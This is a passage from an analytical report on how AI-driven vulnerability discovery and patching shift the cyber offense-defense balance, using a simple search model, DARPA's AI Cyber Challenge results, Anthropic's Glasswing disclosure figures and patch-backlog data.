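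Limits on defenses worked in 1972, when both superpowers expected to lose money in an arms race. Pimpale doubts that a country with a large AI lead would accept such limits, because it would expect to win the race. There are few limits on weapons either. New START, the last treaty that capped American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026, and China has repeatedly refused to negotiate over its arsenal because it has far fewer weapons than the United States. Russian state media reported, however, that Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin agreed at a summit in Shenzhen in November on the need to reduce nuclear risks (Blinova (2026), in *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*).

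## Software vulnerabilities and automated patching

Against missiles and drones, the defender has to buy more interceptors for every weapon the attacker adds. Software defenses can be copied at almost no cost. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use to break into a program, steal data or shut a system down, and a patch is a change to the program that removes the flaw. One patch protects every user who installs it against all later attacks through that flaw.

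Attackers benefit from the low cost of copying software too, because a tool that exploits one flaw works against everyone who hasn't installed the patch. They especially value zero-days, which are flaws the defender doesn't yet know about. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli cyberattack on Iran's nuclear facility at Natanz, used four zero-days in Windows, according to Garfinkel and Dafoe.

### A model of the search

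Garfinkel and Dafoe use a simple model to work out what happens when both sides get better at finding flaws. A system contains N vulnerabilities. The attacker puts in effort A and the defender effort D, and one unit of effort finds one flaw on average. The number of zero-days the attacker can expect is:

Expected zero-days = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The first term is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the rest is the chance that the defender has missed a given one. The min terms are there because neither side can find more than N flaws.

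Suppose a piece of software has 10 flaws, and an attacker and a defender put equal effort into finding them. If each finds one, they have probably found different flaws, so the attacker ends up with 0.9 zero-days on average. That average peaks at 2.5 when each side finds five, then falls to 0.9 when each finds nine and to zero when each finds all 10. Equal increases in effort therefore help the attacker at first and the defender later, a pattern called offensive-then-defensive scaling.

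Here the cost-exchange ratio improves for the defender as both sides search more, whereas in missile defense it slowly worsened as attacks grew. One more unit of attacker effort adds (N − D) / N zero-days, and one more unit of defender effort removes A / N. If a unit costs both sides the same, the ratio is A / (N − D). With 10 flaws, that is 0.25 when each side has found two, 1 when each has found five, and 4 when each has found eight.

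The model assumes that the number of flaws each side finds is proportional to its effort, though Garfinkel and Dafoe conclude that diminishing returns don't change the pattern. It also assumes that the two sides find flaws independently, that nobody adds new flaws, and that the defender fixes each flaw as soon as it finds it. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that none of these last three assumptions holds well, and that slow fixing is the biggest problem for defenders.

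### How well machines find and patch flaws

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025. Teams built fully autonomous systems that used language models to find and patch flaws in real C and Java programs, according to *SoK* (2026), a review of the contest. For the August 2025 final, the organizers planted flaws in the programs. The systems found 54 and patched 43, according to ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*.

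DARPA counts that as 86% of the planted flaws found and 68% patched, up from 37% and 25% in the semifinal a year earlier. Those percentages imply 63 planted flaws, but DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives 70, which would lower the rates to 77% and 61%. Either way, the systems patched about four flaws for every five they found, taking 45 minutes per patch on average.

The average task cost about $152, but a task could be finding a flaw, patching it or checking a report of one. The teams spent $359,000 on computing, or about $8,300 for each of the 43 planted flaws they patched. That figure is high partly because several teams worked on the same flaws, so a single defender would probably pay between $152 and $8,300 per patched flaw.

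Flaws that nobody had planted were harder to fix. The systems found 18, 12 in Java programs and six in C, and produced 11 patches for the Java flaws but none for the C flaws. After the final, DARPA offered the teams up to $1.4 million to search other important software, and by March 2026 they had found 83 flaws, Cybersecurity Dive reported. If DARPA paid the full amount, it spent about $17,000 per flaw.

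Researchers have since used stronger models on a much larger scale. CVE, the public catalog of known vulnerabilities, added more than 100,000 entries in 2026 by mid-November (Abdullahi, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, 2026), compared with 48,150 in all of 2025 (KIberblick, *100.000 CVEs*, 2026). Microsoft published 1,415 vulnerabilities in October, up from about 100 a month before June (Dontje, *There's only so much code*, 2026). Part of the overall rise comes from organizations adding old flaws to the catalog (Help Net Security, *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000*).

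Attackers use very few of these flaws. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) found evidence that attackers had begun exploiting 495 vulnerabilities in the first half of the year, equal to 1.4% of those published, down from 1.9% a year earlier. For flaws that researchers found with AI, the share was 1.3%, or 14 of 1,061. Hinton's *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (2026) reports that attackers had exploited one of Microsoft's 1,415 October flaws when the patches came out. They may exploit some of the others later, since exploitation often starts months after publication.

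Attackers can use AI too. In May 2026 Google identified the first zero-day exploit it believes criminals developed with AI, and stopped them before they could use it on a large scale, according to The Next Web's *Google found the first AI-generated zero-day exploit*. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, thinks frontier AI is for now more likely to help defenders strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws first, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*.

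### When both sides find the same flaws

In 2005 the security researcher Eric Rescorla argued that defenders gain little by searching for flaws, because an attacker is unlikely to find the same ones. The model gives the same result when each side finds only a small share of the flaws. If a system has 1,000 flaws and each side finds 50, the defender's search only reduces the attacker's zero-days from 50 to 47.5.

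AI could change this if both sides use similar models that find similar flaws. Suppose half of the flaws the attacker finds are ones the defender's tools always catch, while the other half are independent. The attacker's peak in the 10-flaw example then falls from 2.5 zero-days to 1.25.

Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) says that different searchers are finding the same flaws more often as models improve. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Project Glasswing has given companies and open-source projects a powerful model, Mythos, to search for vulnerabilities. Its public ledger of findings listed two duplicates in September and 1,670 in November, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a data-transfer tool with billions of installations,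 also sees many duplicates because several people run the same tools (*High volume AI vulnerability reports*, 2026). But these duplicates come from people who report flaws, and attackers who use other models or look at other software might find fewer of the same ones.

Overlap also makes delay more dangerous. Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance each month of finding a flaw that a researcher has already reported. If the patch takes three months, the attacker has a 14% chance of finding the flaw before it arrives. If similar tools raise the monthly chance to 20%, the three-month chance rises to 49%. Cutting the wait to one month lowers it to 20%, and returning it to 14% would require a patch in about three weeks.

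Anthropic is shortening its deadlines for this reason. From January 2027 it will give software maintainers 30 days instead of 90 to fix a serious flaw before it publishes the details, and 45 days for other flaws. It will agree on longer periods for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure. A shorter deadline puts pressure on maintainers, but if they miss it, attackers can learn from the published details about a flaw they can still exploit.

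### Reported but not fixed

Maintainers are far from immediately fixing the flaws that Glasswing finds. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that on November 2 the dashboard's ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to maintainers. The dashboard's summary gives a higher count of 629 patched out of 5,087 reported, or 12% (Anthropic, 2026). In May, the dashboard showed 97 patched out of 1,596, or 6%, according to Openwall (2026), a project that hosts security mailing lists.

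The share has therefore doubled, but the number of reports without a patch has tripled, from about 1,500 to 4,460. Between May and November, reports outnumbered patches by more than six to one. At that rate of patching, clearing the backlog would take almost four years even if Anthropic reported nothing more.

To see what this does to the model, suppose that maintainers fix only a share s of the flaws the defender finds. As long as A and D are no larger than N, the number of flaws the attacker can use is:

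Usable flaws = A × (N − s × D) / N

This counts flaws that the defender knows about but hasn't fixed, as well as zero-days. The table uses N = 10 and equal effort.

| Flaws each side finds | All fixed | 80% fixed | 50% fixed | 12% fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.8 | 4.7 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 2.9 | 4.8 | 7.2 |
| 10 | 0 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 8.8 |

If maintainers fix half or fewer of the flaws that defenders find, the number of unpatched flaws the attacker finds keeps rising as both sides get better at searching. Scaling then favors offense throughout, rather than offense at first and defense later.

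The 12% column is too pessimistic for Glasswing, because many reports are recent and some don't describe real vulnerabilities. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its reports straight to maintainers with a warning that they may contain false positives. Stenberg rejected 19 of 34 such reports about curl. If that rate applied to all 3,225, maintainers would have patched about 19% of the real flaws, still well below half.

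Large vendors do much better than open-source projects. Microsoft's October flaws came with patches, and KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) notes that the ledger omits fixes that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco make in their own products. Dontje thinks large vendors can manage the pressure for now, but describes open-source projects as flooded. The same AI tools could therefore be helping both defenders of Windows and attackers of poorly staffed projects.

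### What defenders pay for

Searching for vulnerabilities is now a tiny part of the cost. Stenberg quotes an example from the company Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a 1.8-million-line business program cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Having engineers check them at 30 minutes each would cost $128,000, or about $36 per finding, compared with about 9 cents to produce each one.

By November, Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 possible vulnerabilities, and outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them. The reviewers confirmed 94.2%, but this figure includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers decline to fix, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). It therefore overstates the share of findings that lead to useful repairs.

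Checking a report at curl takes hours to days, and the better reports take longer. The fix is usually quick once Stenberg has confirmed the flaw. Fixes may not be quick for every project, since the contest systems produced no patches for the real flaws in C, and some flaws require changes to a technical standard that many programs share. Someone must also test that a patch leaves the rest of the program working.

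An attacker with 3,560 findings can try the promising ones and stop when one works, but a maintainer who checks only those may leave a real flaw in place. This advantage for attackers would shrink if AI became good at checking its own findings, which would probably help defenders more than further improvements in search.

Installing a patch can cost more than confirming and fixing the flaw. Suppose an engineer costs $72 an hour, the rate implied by Contrast Security's example, and spends four hours on each report. Stenberg had confirmed six of the 25 curl reports he had decided on, so each confirmed flaw would cost about $1,200 to identify. Another four hours for the fix would bring the total to about $1,500. If 10,000 organizations then each spent an hour testing and installing the patch, they would spend $720,000 in total.

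Each organization still pays only $72, and software that updates itself costs its users almost nothing to patch. But the burden of checking and fixing often falls on people other than those who benefit. Stenberg describes open-source maintainers as understaffed, underfunded and overworked, while the companies that rely on their code like getting it for free.

Nobody can yet calculate a reliable cost-exchange ratio between these costs and the attacker's. Lohn's *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) reports that estimates of an offensive cyber operation's cost vary by six orders of magnitude. The paper collects nine arguments for an attacker's advantage and nine for a defender's, and concludes that no single answer covers the whole field. Small organizations, for example, can't afford large security teams.

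### Flaws that already have a patch

Attackers can learn of a flaw from its published patch, and AI helps them work out how to exploit it before everyone has installed the fix. Google counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. It attributes the rise mainly to attackers exploiting publicly known flaws faster, rather than to a surge in zero-days (Greig (2026), in *Google*). One of its analysts suggested that attackers may find it easier to use AI on patches and announcements than to look for new flaws.

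VulnCheck's data, which cover more exploited flaws than Google's, show a similar trend. The median time from a flaw's publication to its first known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026, according to VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026). Attackers were already using about 23% of the exploited flaws when they were published. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model counts only zero-days, so it excludes the other 77%.

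A Moody's study, which Infosecurity Magazine covered in October, found that organizations typically take three months to patch flaws that attackers are exploiting. If that figure is comparable with VulnCheck's 80 days, the typical patch arrives after the typical attack begins. However, the number of flaws that attackers began exploiting within 31 days of publication stayed roughly the same, at about 200 in the first half of 2026, even though researchers published far more flaws.

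Some organizations never install the patch. The seventh most frequently attacked vulnerability of 2025 was in Adobe ColdFusion, a tool for building websites, though a fix had been available for 10 years (Cisco's *Modernizing U.S. Critical Infrastructure for the AI Era*). Attackers often get in through unpatched devices and old equipment at the edge of a network (Cisco Talos' *Inside the Talos 2025 Year in Review*).

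Other systems have no free patch to install. Microsoft ended free support for Windows 10 in October 2025, so many users now have to pay for security updates (Cisco Talos' *Trick, treat, repeat*). AI might make it affordable to write patches for abandoned software, but somebody would still have to find the machines that run it, test the patch and accept the risk that installing it will disrupt operations.

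### New code

Developers keep adding flaws to software while defenders remove them. Suppose developers add 100 flaws a year, and defenders find and fix half of all existing flaws each year. The total settles at 200, because defenders then remove 100 a year, as many as developers add. Now suppose AI doubles the amount of new code without reducing the number of flaws per line, and also raises the share of flaws that defenders remove to 80%. The total still rises to 250. If AI also halved the number of flaws per line, the total would fall to 125.

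It is unclear which case is closer to reality. *Enterprise Applications Carry 4.31x More Critical and High Vulnerabilities* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the software company Sonatype found businesses creating software faster while vulnerability levels rise. That would fit the first case, but better search would also raise the number of known vulnerabilities. AI-written code could become safer if developers had AI check it before release, when a fix costs little and nobody has to install a patch.

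Dontje expects the surge in reported flaws to level off once researchers have worked through decades of old code and developers check new code with AI. Writing for Google, deSouza (2026) similarly expects code to become harder to exploit than ever after a "critical window of risk" (*Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*). These forecasts match the model's long-run result, but both come from companies that sell security products.

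### Signs that defenders are gaining

The number of recorded vulnerabilities can't show whether attackers or defenders are winning, because it rises when researchers search harder. The share that attackers exploit can also mislead. By Dontje's figures, recorded vulnerabilities rose 105% in a year and known exploited ones rose 37%, so the exploited share fell by a third even though users faced more flaws that attackers were using. A fall in the number of exploited flaws, or in the damage they cause, would be much better evidence that defenders are gaining.

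Repeated searches of the same old code would show whether defenders are running out of flaws. If stronger models find fewer serious flaws each time, the remaining stock is probably shrinking. Stenberg says new findings tend to be less serious, as one would expect if the stock had begun to shrink.

The overlap between independent searches gives a rough estimate of the total number of flaws. If two searches each find 100 flaws and share five, the total is around 2,000 (100 × 100 / 5). If they share 50, the total is around 200, and the two searches together have already found three-quarters of them. Two similar models may miss the same flaws, which would make the estimate too low, so a useful test would compare very different tools.

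Defenders also need to fix flaws faster than researchers report them and install patches faster than attackers exploit them. Glasswing's backlog would have to shrink, with maintainers patching well over half of the real flaws. The typical time to install a patch would have to fall from about three months to well under the 80 days attackers now take, and keep falling if attackers speed up.
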